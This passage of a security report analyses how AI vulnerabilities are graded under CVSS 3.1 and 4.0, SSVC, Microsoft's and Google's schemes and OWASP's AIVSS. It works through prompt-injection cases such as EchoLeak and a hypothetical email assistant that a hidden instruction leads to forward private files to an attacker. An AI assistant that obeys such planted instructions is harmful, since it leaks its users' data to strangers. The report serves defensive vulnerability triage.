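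This approach has precedents. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to also publish the vector, the list of choices behind the score. CERT/CC goes further in its own version of CVSS v4, which uses tables to turn the choices into a band such as "high" and gives no numerical score.

However, a profile doesn't show a security team what to repair first. SSVC deals with this by having each group of users agree in advance on a table that gives a decision for every combination of facts. These tables typically have 30 to 100 rows. The profile above would need up to 60, because it has three states of normal function (full, reduced or stopped), five possibilities for unintended actions (none, or one of the four pairs) and four grades of disclosure. A bank and a carmaker could choose different decisions for the same row, and each could add a column for safety or recovery if willing to maintain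 a longer table.

The profile seems the better repair because it deals with both the order and the disclosure gap. No records outside the original paper appear to use the seven levels yet, so introducing the profile now would cause little disruption. An organisation that wants to keep the single number could still add the disclosure grade, which takes only one more judgement per vulnerability.

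## How do the levels translate into CVSS scores?

A security team will probably need a CVSS score to rank an AI vulnerability alongside its other repairs, because most of the other items on its list have one. The seven levels can supply part of that score, since two of the choices a CVSS assessor makes resemble the levels' distinctions between directed and undirected actions and between actions in and out of bounds. The calculations here use version 3.1, although FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *CoSA* that version 3 is still the most common in vulnerability databases and in industry.

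### The eight base metrics

To get a base score, the assessor chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and a formula replaces most of those values with fixed numbers.

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
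| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much of each the attack destroys | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

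A security authority is whatever enforces the access rules, such as an application or an operating system. Scope determines which version of the formula applies and has no number of its own. A change of Scope also raises the number for Low privileges to 0.68 and the number for High privileges to 0.5.

Assessors write their choices as a vector. For example, AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N means that anyone can reliably carry out the attack over a network without an account or help from a user.

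### The formula

The specification from FIRST first combines the three kinds of loss into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Each further loss adds less than the one before. One High loss gives an ISS of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91. The rest of the calculation depends on Scope:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × ISS | 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15 |
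| Exploitability | 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI | The same |
| Base score | Impact + Exploitability | 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability) |

The assessor rounds the result up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, no matter how easy the attack is. The term with the fifteenth power makes almost no difference except in the worst cases, where it lowers the impact by up to about 0.6.

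Suppose an attacker can use the bank's public web form to choose which loans the model approves. Integrity is High, there is no other loss, and Scope is unchanged:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- ISS = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Base score = 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

### Matching the levels to the metrics

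A Low integrity rating is the nearest CVSS equivalent of an undirected action. FIRST uses it when an attacker can modify data but "does not have control over the consequence of a modification". The match is imperfect because Low also covers an attacker who has control but can change only a little, and because it requires that the change have no direct, serious effect. The definition of Low confidentiality similarly describes an attacker who can't control what information leaks.

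Scope is the nearest equivalent of bounds, but the two can differ in either direction. A robot that swings its arm past its joint limits is out of bounds, but Scope is unchanged if this affects nothing outside the robot's own security authority. Corrupting the connected database in Pispa and Halunen's Level 6 example may not change Scope either, because FIRST counts a database that serves only one application as part of that application, even if the database has its own access rules. Scope is unchanged if the bank's loan model is the only program that uses the database, but it changes if the payments department uses it too.

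Scope avoids one fault of the technical reading of bounds, under which a bank could lower an agent's level by giving it administrator access. Assessors record what the attacker gains, so wider permissions can't reduce the impact. If an attacker uses an agent to delete a shared customer database, integrity and availability are High and Scope is Changed. The score is 10.0 when the agent already has access. If the attacker must also get past an access control that makes success unreliable, Attack Complexity is High and the score is 8.7.

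The mapping in the next table is this report's own, not Pispa and Halunen's. All seven rows use the metrics for the easiest kind of attack, AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, which give an exploitability sub-score of 3.89. Any metric not listed is None, or Unchanged for Scope.

| Level | Impact metrics | Base score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | None | 0.0 | None |
| Level 2 | A:L | 5.3 | Medium |
| Level 3 | A:H | 7.5 | High |
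| Level 4 | I:L | 5.3 | Medium |
| Level 5 | I:H | 7.5 | High |
| Level 6 | S:C, I:L, A:L | 7.2 | High |
| Level 7 | S:C, C:H, I:H, A:H | 10.0 | Critical |

The Level 6 score includes a small loss of availability because people may be unable to use parts of a corrupted database. The Level 7 score is based on the strict description of that level as full control.

### Why the scores do not rise with the levels

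The score falls from Level 3 to Level 4 and again from Level 5 to Level 6. The first fall occurs because Levels 2 and 3 are a small and a large loss of availability, while Levels 4 and 5 are a small and a large loss of integrity. The formula weights availability and integrity equally, so Levels 4 and 5 get the same scores as Levels 2 and 3.

The second fall depends on how the formula weighs control against bounds. Its preference is clearer if integrity and Scope are the only impact metrics that vary:

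| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| I:L (undirected) | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| I:H (directed) | 7.5 | 8.6 |

Gaining control adds 2.2 points when Scope is unchanged and 2.8 when it is changed. Leaving the bounds adds 0.5 or 1.1. A directed action within bounds therefore gets a higher CVSS score than an undirected one outside them, whereas Pispa and Halunen rank the undirected one higher.

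This is weak evidence that Pispa and Halunen chose the wrong order. FIRST's committee sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula's numbers until it roughly reproduced those bands. The weights therefore reflect what experts thought about ordinary software, and they may be wrong for an agent, which can do much more once it leaves its bounds than a word processor can.

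Level 4 is also hard to place. If the loan system misjudges applications at random, the attacker doesn't control the result, which suggests Low. But the bank may lose millions, and FIRST uses High when a modification has a direct, serious consequence, even if the attacker can modify only some of the data. With I:H, Level 4 scores 7.5, the same as Level 5, so the score no longer shows whether the attacker directed the system's actions. High seems better for a loan system that decides without human review. Low suits a system whose random errors are only a nuisance, such as one that sorts incoming mail.

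Scoring a vulnerability directly is usually better than converting its level. The scores below all assume the same easy attack, although some of these cases would be harder to exploit in practice.

| Case | Level | Score converted from the level | Impact metrics chosen directly | Direct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One past customer's default revealed | Level 1 | 0.0 | C:L | 5.3 |
| Finances of all past borrowers revealed | Level 1 | 0.0 | C:H | 7.5 |
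| Collision avoidance disabled | Level 3 | 7.5 | A:H | 7.5 |
| Minor log scrambled | Level 6 | 7.2 | S:C, I:L | 5.8 |
| Some control of the infotainment system | Level 7 | 10.0 | S:C, I:L | 5.8 |

The direct scores are higher for the loss of collision avoidance than for partial control of the infotainment system, which matches Pispa and Halunen's own view of their severity. They also account for leaks, which the levels don't. But they can't reflect the fact that one of these attacks could kill somebody, because FIRST says that a threat to life or property is outside the scope of CVSS 3.1.

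Small differences between scores deserve little attention. FIRST accepts that a combination of metrics may score up to half a point outside its intended band, so one that its experts would call "high" could score from 6.6 to 9.3. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, the draft of the study by Mell and colleagues, found a smaller acceptable deviation of 0.20 points. Levels 5 and 6 are 0.3 points apart in the mapping, which is too small a difference to establish which is worse.

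### What the fixed exploitability hides

An attack that puts the loan model at Level 5 scores 7.5 only if it is easy. Changing one exploitability metric at a time gives these results:

| Condition | Score for a Level 5 attack (I:H) |
|---|---|
| Anyone can do it over a network | 7.5 |
| The attacker needs an ordinary account | 6.5 |
| A user has to do something first | 6.5 |
| The attacker needs local access | 6.2 |
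| Success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | 5.9 |
| The attacker needs administrator access | 4.9 |
| The attacker must touch the system | 4.6 |

The bottom two scores are lower than the 5.3 for an easy Level 2 attack, which only degrades output. That is reasonable for a severity score, but it means readers can't infer the level from the score.

Choosing these values requires knowledge of the whole product. Jiang and colleagues describe a flaw in an image-processing library where the faulty function reads bytes from memory. An analyst who saw only that function might choose Local. The National Vulnerability Database chose Network, perhaps because other code in the library has a setting for images fetched over the internet. Similarly, an analyst who saw only the file containing the bank's loan model couldn't tell whether the public can reach the model.

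Some AI attacks fit none of the options well. Physical seems closest for the altered stop sign, since the attack doesn't use a network or need access to the car's software. But FIRST defines Physical as touching or manipulating the vulnerable component, and the attacker touches only the sign. With Physical, the attack scores 2.4, in the low band, if the integrity impact is Low, and 4.6 if it is High. Both scores look far too low for an attack that can make a car fail to stop.

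Attacks that succeed only sometimes are also hard to score. FIRST says Attack Complexity is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and High if success requires a measurable amount of effort each time and can't be had at will. A prompt injection that works in 3% of attempts seems to be High, but an attacker who can automate the attempts may eventually succeed with hardly any effort, which suggests Low. A Level 5 attack scores 5.9 with High and 7.5 with Low. An assessor should probably choose Low if nothing limits the number of attempts and failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker.

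### Adjusting the score for one organisation

CVSS 3.1 also has environmental metrics, which let an organisation adapt the base score to its own circumstances. The job-description trick is at Level 1 if an employee catches every bad approval in time, but its base score remains 7.5 because FIRST excludes defences specific to one target from that score. The bank can resolve this apparent conflict by setting its own Modified Integrity to None, which lowers its environmental score to 0.0. A bank without such an employee would keep the 7.5.

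Environmental metrics also help with the order of Levels 3 and 4. An organisation can rate how much it depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the formula multiplies each loss by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 to match. An attack that stops a system scores 7.5 by default. The score rises to 9.3 if a stoppage would be catastrophic, as with an AI system that sets insulin doses, and falls to 5.7 if the owner could easily manage without the system for a while.

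FIRST says that organisations typically publish only base metrics, so each user has to make these adjustments. A team facing thousands of new vulnerabilities may never do so.

### A flaw shared by most machine learning

In their 2020 paper, Spring and colleagues tried to score VU#425163, a vulnerability that CERT/CC had published. It belongs to no particular product and lets an attacker make classifiers trained by gradient descent give arbitrary wrong answers. Gradient descent is the standard method of improving a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors.

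Spring and colleagues judged that an attacker could plausibly force the error remotely, automate the attack, and carry it out without an account or a user's help, which gives AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N. They set Scope to Changed because a wrong classification can alter the behaviour of the car or robot that contains the model. They set Integrity to High because the model's answers are wrong, and Availability to High because the same flaw could force a self-driving car to change lanes and crash. The score was 10.0, even with no loss of confidentiality.

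They thought this score was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with those of other vulnerabilities. They struggled most with the "reasonable worst case", because people can use an algorithm in so many ways that it is hard to say which are reasonable. They weren't sure whether the flaw was exceptionally bad or CVSS was the wrong tool, but they suspected the latter. Others had already complained that CVSS works poorly for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots.

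The formula shows how much depends on the imagined car:

| Assumed use | Metrics | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An app that occasionally mislabels holiday photos | I:L | 5.3 |
| A loan system | I:H | 7.5 |
| A robot that makes wrong movements but keeps running | S:C, I:H | 8.6 |
| A self-driving car that crashes | S:C, I:H, A:H | 10.0 |

All four uses share one weakness, and Spring and colleagues conclude that the CVE rules would require a single identifier for it, because nobody knows a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. If that single record had a score of 10.0, the owner of the photo app would be expected to treat mislabelled pictures as an emergency. Some of their colleagues at CERT/CC thought such flaws belonged in a list of general weakness types instead. That seems right, and assessors could then score each product that has the weakness.

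Their suspicion of CVSS is not based on comparing it with a better score. They recommend SSVC, the decision method they helped develop, as easier to adapt to machine learning, but they do not report using it on VU#425163. SSVC would at least let the owners of the car and the photo app make different decisions about the same record.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, is a more ordinary test, because it affects one product from one vendor. The product is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The description in the public record is a single sentence, according to which an "AI command injection" allows an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, reproduces the scores from both Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD):

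| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

The two vectors have the same ratings for how easy the attack is and how much information it exposes. The 1.8-point difference comes entirely from Scope and integrity. Changing only integrity in the NVD's vector raises the score from 7.5 to 8.2, and changing only Scope raises it to 8.6, so reaching the critical band takes both changes.

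The record includes no explanation for either choice. Microsoft knows how Copilot is built, so it may have known that the attack crossed from one security authority to another. The NVD's analysts may have had only public information, including a title with the phrase "information disclosure vulnerability" and no reference to a loss of integrity. The difference may also be ordinary disagreement, since studies have found that trained assessors often disagree about CVSS metrics.

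Microsoft's choice on integrity seems better, because an assistant that follows a stranger's instructions is no longer doing what its user asked, even if it changes no files. Scope is harder to judge from outside. If Copilot and the documents it read were under the same access controls, Unchanged would be right and the score would be 8.2.

Even CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which uses SSVC, changed its rating of the technical impact. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA chose "partial" on 11 June 2025, the day the record appeared. The current record, which GCVE reproduces, has a rating of "total" dated 14 June. In February 2026, Microsoft also changed the type of weakness from command injection to a broader category for injection of any kind, possibly because text that misleads a language model is not a command in the usual sense.

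EchoLeak is a directed action, at Level 7 on the authorisation reading, because customers don't authorise an assistant to send their information to strangers. On the technical reading, it would be at Level 5 if Copilot used only the access it already had. In that case, the best short rating would be "Level 7, using existing permissions". The disclosure grade would be D2 if the attacker could choose what to take and D1 otherwise. The public record is too brief to establish whether Copilot used only its existing access or whether the attacker had that choice.

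The mapping converts Level 7 to 10.0, which is higher than both published scores for EchoLeak. The mapping treats Level 7 as a total loss of integrity and availability, but EchoLeak didn't stop Copilot or, as far as the record shows, give the attacker general control of anything. Level 7 covers such a wide range of impacts that a score derived from it will often be too high.

Microsoft's full vector also includes temporal metrics, which reflect conditions at a given time. They record that no exploit code was available, that an official fix existed and that the vendor had confirmed the flaw. Together they lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, below the critical band. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it was responsible for the repair regardless of the score. A customer reading the record would mainly want to know whether anyone had taken its data, which neither score shows.

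### Two more Copilot records

Microsoft gave another Copilot disclosure flaw the same vector in October 2025. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the flaw's base score as 9.3 and its temporal score as 8.1. The matching vectors suggest that Microsoft scores such leaks consistently, though two records are too few to be sure.

Vulnerabilities with identical CVSS scores, like these two, can have quite different chances of exploitation. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. STAR Labs gives 0.5% for the October flaw, and GCVE gives 7.2% for EchoLeak in mid-November 2026. The comparison is rough because the estimates may come from different dates, and EchoLeak's figure was below 0.4% in July 2025.

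A 2026 record, reproduced by the security company Intruder, concerns tampering instead of disclosure. It describes a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker tamper with something in Microsoft Copilot over a network. The attack is easy and causes a High loss of integrity, with no other loss and no change of Scope. These metrics exactly match the Level 5 row of the mapping, so the vulnerability also scores 7.5.

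That doesn't prove the vulnerability is at Level 5. The description omits what the attacker can change and whether they can choose the result. If they can only cause random but serious damage, the vulnerability belongs at Level 4. If Copilot alters something customers never authorised it to touch, the vulnerability could be at Level 6 or 7 even though Scope is unchanged. An assessor would need a fuller account of the attack to choose the level.

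### The authority an attacker gains

Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust complains in SC Media that CVSS covers what an attacker needs at the start, which he calls the entry state, much more fully than what they hold at the end, which he calls the exit state. Privileges Required covers much of the entry state, but nothing in the vector records the exit state, such as an administrator's account on one machine or control of a server that every other machine trusts.

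One of Greene's examples is CVE-2026-76460, a flaw in a Cisco product that manages access to networks. The vector shows that the attacker needs no privileges and that Scope changes, but not that the attacker can end up running commands as root, the most powerful account on the system. Greene says this appears only in a note about signs of compromise.

Another example is a pair of Cisco flaws from 2023. The first gave an outsider a highly privileged account, and the second turned that account into root access, which the attacker used to install persistent malware. Greene accepts the second flaw's score of 7.2 as accurate but points out that it doesn't show the flaw's role in the attack. The formula gives 7.2 to a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability if the attacker first needs high privileges and Scope is unchanged. The mapping above also gives 7.2 to an attack that scrambles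 part of a neighbouring database at random.

Greene proposes adding separate fields to vulnerability records for the authority an attacker needs and the authority they gain. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing privileges, so it would benefit if security teams paid more attention to privileges. He also goes too far when he says a vulnerability scored at 10 is operationally ineffective unless it lands on a privilege boundary. An attack could stop a hospital's dosing system without giving the attacker any new authority.

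His complaint is still a good one for agents. An attacker who hijacks an agent can use whatever accounts and tools it has, which vary by customer. If an assistant works with its user's permissions, the same hidden instruction might expose a few letters if the user is a clerk, or a planned merger if the user is the chief executive. The vendor can publish only one base score for both cases.

The seven levels have the same weakness. "Level 7" could mean that the attacker can send one unauthorised email or that they can run any command on the bank's servers. Adding Greene's exit state would help, for example "Level 7, with the permissions of a developer's account". A vendor could state the default permissions and leave each customer to fill in its own. OWASP has also decided that agents need more than the standard metrics, and is extending CVSS for them.

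### What version 4.0 changes

CVSS 4.0 has no Scope metric. In a preview of the change, the security company Rapid7 (2023) described Scope as often criticised and misused. Assessors now record impacts on the vulnerable system separately from impacts on "subsequent systems", meaning anything else the attack damages. They rate each of the three kinds of loss for both, so there are six impact metrics instead of three.

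Version 4.0 scores the vulnerable system and subsequent systems separately, which suits attacks on agents. Suppose an injected instruction makes the bank's agent give slightly wrong answers and also wipes a database that other departments use. Under version 3.1, once Scope has changed, the assessor scores only the component that suffers the worst outcome, so the vector omits the wrong answers. Under version 4.0, the assessor can record a Low loss of integrity for the agent and High losses for the database. The metrics for the vulnerable system would mostly describe Levels 2 to 5, and those for subsequent systems would describe the effects on other systems at Levels 6 and 7. The robot that exceeds its joint limits is still an exception, because it damages no other system.

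Even with Scope dropped, an assessor must still decide where the AI system ends, such as whether a connected database is part of the agent or a subsequent system. The new metrics also don't specify the authority an attacker gains, so Greene's complaint still applies.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) also changes how it treats unreliable attacks. Attack Complexity now covers only the defences an attacker must get around, and FIRST says it is unrelated to how many attempts an attack takes. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise from how the system runs. FIRST's example is a race condition, where the attack works only if events happen in the right order, so the attacker may have to try several times. A language model that chooses its words partly at random seems similar. But Attack Requirements has only two values, None and Present, so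 an attack that works 3% of the time could get the same value as one that works 60% of the time.

User Interaction, by contrast, has gained a third value. The metric is now Passive if the user does something ordinary, such as opening a web page, and Active if they knowingly import a file or dismiss a warning. Passive fits well when a hidden instruction in an email takes effect only once the user next asks an assistant to summarise their messages. Under version 3.1, the assessor would have to choose between None and Required, and the choice would change the score of a Level 5 attack by about one point.

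Version 4.0 also has two ways to record danger to people. A vendor can fill in a supplemental metric called Safety, which doesn't affect the score. A customer can enter Safety as the value for a loss of integrity or availability in a subsequent system, which counts towards the customer's environmental score. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* defines the Safety value by whether the attack could predictably injure someone.

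The carmaker could therefore publish a safety warning about the disabled collision-avoidance system without changing its score. A company that runs a fleet of those cars would have to add the danger to the score and recalculate it. To make such differences visible, FIRST asks publishers to label a score CVSS-B if it uses only base metrics and CVSS-BE if it also includes the customer's environment.

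## How do severity schemes made for AI grade the same vulnerabilities?

Microsoft, Google and OWASP have each published a scheme for grading AI vulnerabilities. Security teams can also use SSVC, which leads to a decision about repairs instead of a grade.

One case makes the four schemes easier to compare. Suppose a bank employee uses an email assistant that can read the employee's messages and files and send mail. An attacker sends the employee a message with a hidden instruction, and the assistant forwards private files to the attacker. The attacker chose the files and the destination, and the bank never authorised the assistant to send private files to strangers, so the attack is at Level 7, using existing permissions, with disclosure grade D2.

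### Microsoft: effects on other users

Microsoft's early guidance on sorting reports of AI flaws (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) described threats such as data poisoning and model stealing and gave examples, but it had no severity levels. In 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced a scheme that did. Microsoft has since revised the scheme, and the current version has two categories of vulnerability.

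The first, inference manipulation, covers attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model. It includes prompt injection and input perturbation, which is Microsoft's term for adversarial examples. The grade depends on the result of the attack and on whether a user has to do anything:

| Result of the attack | User action needed | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf | None | Critical |
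| The same | One or more clicks, for example | Important |
| The attacker only influences the output | Not specified | None shown |

The email attack is Critical if the assistant acts as soon as the message arrives, and Important if the employee has to click on something first. Microsoft does not say whether a routine request such as "summarise my inbox" counts as user action. Read literally, the term includes such a request, because the attack fails without one. This may matter little for repairs, since Microsoft says in its classification for online services that it always prioritises fixing both Important and Critical flaws.

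In 2023, Microsoft used the term "command injection" because it did not consider inserting text into a prompt a vulnerability in itself. An instruction that made the model perform a completely different task would qualify, but irrelevant text would not. The current version of its severity scheme uses the more familiar term "prompt injection" and still requires a specific effect on security.

The second category, inferential information disclosure, covers attackers who use a model's answers to work out something confidential. The severity depends on what they learn and how sensitive it is:

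| What the attacker learns | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A property of the whole training set | Moderate | Low | Low |
| An unknown detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A training record itself | Important | Moderate | Low |
| The model's design or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
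| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

These grades supply much of the detail about disclosure that the seven levels lack, since all the leaks in the table could be at Level 1. They also account for how sensitive the data are, so the membership inference on public data that Fazelnia and colleagues scored 9.0 would be graded only Low.

These grades can differ, though, even when the attacker learns the same fact. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a named person defaulted on a loan. If the bank trained a model on all its borrowers, the attacker would have to infer a detail of that person's record, which is graded Important. If the bank trained the model only on borrowers who defaulted, membership inference would be enough, and that is graded only Moderate. An assessor could correct for this by grading what the attacker learns instead of the technique.

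The table also doesn't distinguish between reconstructing one borrower's record and reconstructing every borrower's. The disclosure grades D2 and D3 make this distinction but don't show how sensitive the records are, so the two systems would work well together.

### Why Microsoft leaves out effects on the attacker alone

In 2023, Microsoft said that a manipulated response was out of scope if only the attacker saw it. It asked researchers to report such cases through the product's feedback channels, like other bugs that do not affect security. It gave higher severity to responses that other users saw or that influenced decisions about them. In the current version, the Critical and Important grades for inference manipulation both still require an effect on another user.

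This rule makes sense for an office assistant, because someone who tricks the assistant into insulting them harms no one else, and Microsoft's security staff have more urgent work. But it works badly for the loan model. A fraudster who gets a loan approved by changing a job description doesn't take another user's data or act on another user's behalf. Read literally, the current table has no severity for this Level 5 attack, even if it costs the bank millions.

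Microsoft wrote the scheme for its own products, where the victim is usually another customer, so a bank that borrowed it would need to extend it to cover harm to the organisation running the model. Microsoft also reserves the right to classify anything the tables don't cover.

Microsoft also handles harmful content separately. It lists kinds of content it may investigate, including hate speech, election misinformation and information on chemical or biological weapons that is not readily available to the public. Microsoft rules each report in or out of scope but doesn't rate its severity. The decision depends partly on how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was already available. Microsoft describes this as an emerging area and expects to revise the list.

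Not rating content is defensible, because a severity rating based on stolen data and unauthorised actions would be a poor measure of the harm from a hateful paragraph. But the rule about effects on the attacker can't justify leaving out all jailbreaks. If a model helps an attacker plan a fraud, the victim loses money even though only the attacker sees the answer. The content list covers some of these cases under malicious uses.

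Two other changes since 2023 narrow the scheme. The current version no longer has the model manipulation category, which covered data poisoning and model poisoning. The earlier version also treated extracting a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) as a kind of disclosure, but the current one says this is not a vulnerability.

### Google: payment by effect and product

Google grades AI vulnerabilities through a reward programme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws in its products. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate programme for AI in October 2025, after Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the AI programme covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or another generative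 system is an integral part of the problem. The bank's loan model would not count, because it only classifies applications.

TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that the programme has eight categories. The top one, for rogue actions, covers attacks that "modify the state of the victim's account or data" and clearly affect security. Theft of sensitive data has a separate category. The maximum reward depends on both the effect and the product, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains:

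- For rogue actions, Google pays up to $20,000 in flagship products, such as Search, Gemini Apps and the main Workspace applications, and up to $15,000 in standard products, such as AI Studio.
- For theft of sensitive data, it pays up to $15,000 in both flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 in its other products.

Google pays up to $5,000 for lesser effects, such as enabling phishing or stealing a model, according to *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025). The most it would pay for one report, after applying its multipliers, is $30,000.

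One of Google's examples is very close to the email case. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes it as a prompt injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google treats this as data theft, so the maximum reward in Gmail would be $15,000 before any multiplier. If the hidden instruction also made the assistant delete the employee's files, the attack would fit the description of a rogue action and the maximum would rise to $20,000.

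Google uses a prompt injection as an example, even though SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both report that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are out of scope. Google probably does not pay for the technique alone, so a hidden instruction that makes the assistant say something silly would earn nothing, while one that makes it send out private mail would qualify because of the theft.

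Google says it leaves out content problems because its staff need to know which model produced an answer and in what context, which the feedback button inside a product records automatically. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the remedy is usually further safety training across the whole model. Because that differs from closing one loophole, a separate channel seems reasonable, though it gives researchers less financial incentive to report such problems.

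The new programme also combines rewards for security flaws with those for abuse. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a loophole that needs fixing from an ordinary feature that someone can misuse. The distinction is hard to maintain for agents. The attack on the email assistant, for example, misuses its useful ability to forward files. One panel now considers both kinds of reward and pays whichever is higher, so a researcher doesn't have to decide which kind of problem it is.

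Google and Microsoft grade some effects differently. Microsoft gives data theft and privileged actions the same grade, while Google pays more for rogue actions than for data theft, though only in its flagship products. They differ more on model theft, which Microsoft rates Critical when the weights are confidential and Google puts among the lesser effects. Rewards are only a rough guide to severity, because Google also uses them to attract researchers to the flaws it most wants to find.

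Google may soon provide better evidence of how it applies its categories. Under the policy in *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish most reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000. It is unclear from the announcement whether this includes the AI programme. If it does, outsiders could get much fuller accounts of serious attacks than the single sentence in the public record for EchoLeak.

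### OWASP: a CVSS score with an increase for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and raises it to reflect what an agent can do. The latest version appears to be 0.8, released in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

OWASP gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. In a tool that only produces reports, the flaw scores 8.0. In an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, the same flaw does more damage, so OWASP wants a higher score.

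The starting score must come from CVSS 4.0, because its separate ratings for subsequent systems can record damage that spreads from one agent to others. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors. The right-hand column shows OWASP's scores for one of its examples, in which an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant until the assistant gives inaccurate answers.

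| Factor | What raises the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | It can use many tools, or powerful ones | 0 |
| Language | Ordinary language controls its plans and actions | 1 |
| Context | It bases decisions on broad information about its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | It may respond differently to the same input | 1 |
| Opacity | People can't trace why it acted | 1 |
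| Persistence | It remembers things between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | It can take on different roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent interaction | It works with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | It can change its own instructions, tools or code | 1 |
| **Factor sum** | | **6.5** |

The sum goes into the formula for the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), which is the amount the agent's abilities add to the CVSS score:

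AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

The first part is the CVSS score subtracted from the maximum of 10. The factor sum determines how much of that difference the agent's abilities add to the score. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default, arguing that attacks written in ordinary language need little technical preparation and that AI can quickly turn a published description into an attack.

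The final score is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1.00 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested. The default is 1.00.

OWASP gives the assistant's flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of only 2.1. The attack is complex and requires active interaction, and it causes only Low losses of confidentiality and integrity. With the default multipliers, the calculation is:

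- AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.981
- AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.981) × 1.00 = 7.081, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw has gone from Low to High, although the agent has no relevant tools and the attack only makes its answers inaccurate. The High rating also depends on OWASP's doubtful decision to give the full point for self-modification because the attack changes the agent's goal. Under OWASP's own scoring guide, only agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate or run code, get the full point, while those that can only update their own prompts or settings get 0.5. With 0.5, the final score would be 6.7, which is Medium.

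### What the AIVSS formula does to the ranking

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and should not be averaged. It also tells assessors to treat all scores in one band as equivalent when setting priorities, because the decimals do not measure real differences in harm. This is good advice for readers of the final score, but the formula subtracts, multiplies and adds CVSS scores as if the distances between them had a fixed meaning.

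Prioritization then depends heavily on the bands, but the formula pushes most vulnerabilities into the top two. Of OWASP's ten examples, three start as Critical, three as High, three as Medium and one as Low. After the increase, seven are Critical and three are High. A bank with several agents could end up with a long list of Critical flaws that OWASP tells it to treat as equally urgent.

AIVSS also shrinks the differences between flaws. If two flaws both have the online assistant's factor scores and the default multipliers, a gap of one CVSS point becomes 0.37 AIVSS points, and their order stays the same. The order can change only when the factors, the threat or the defences differ. OWASP intends such changes when it says that its ranking should replace the CVSS one.

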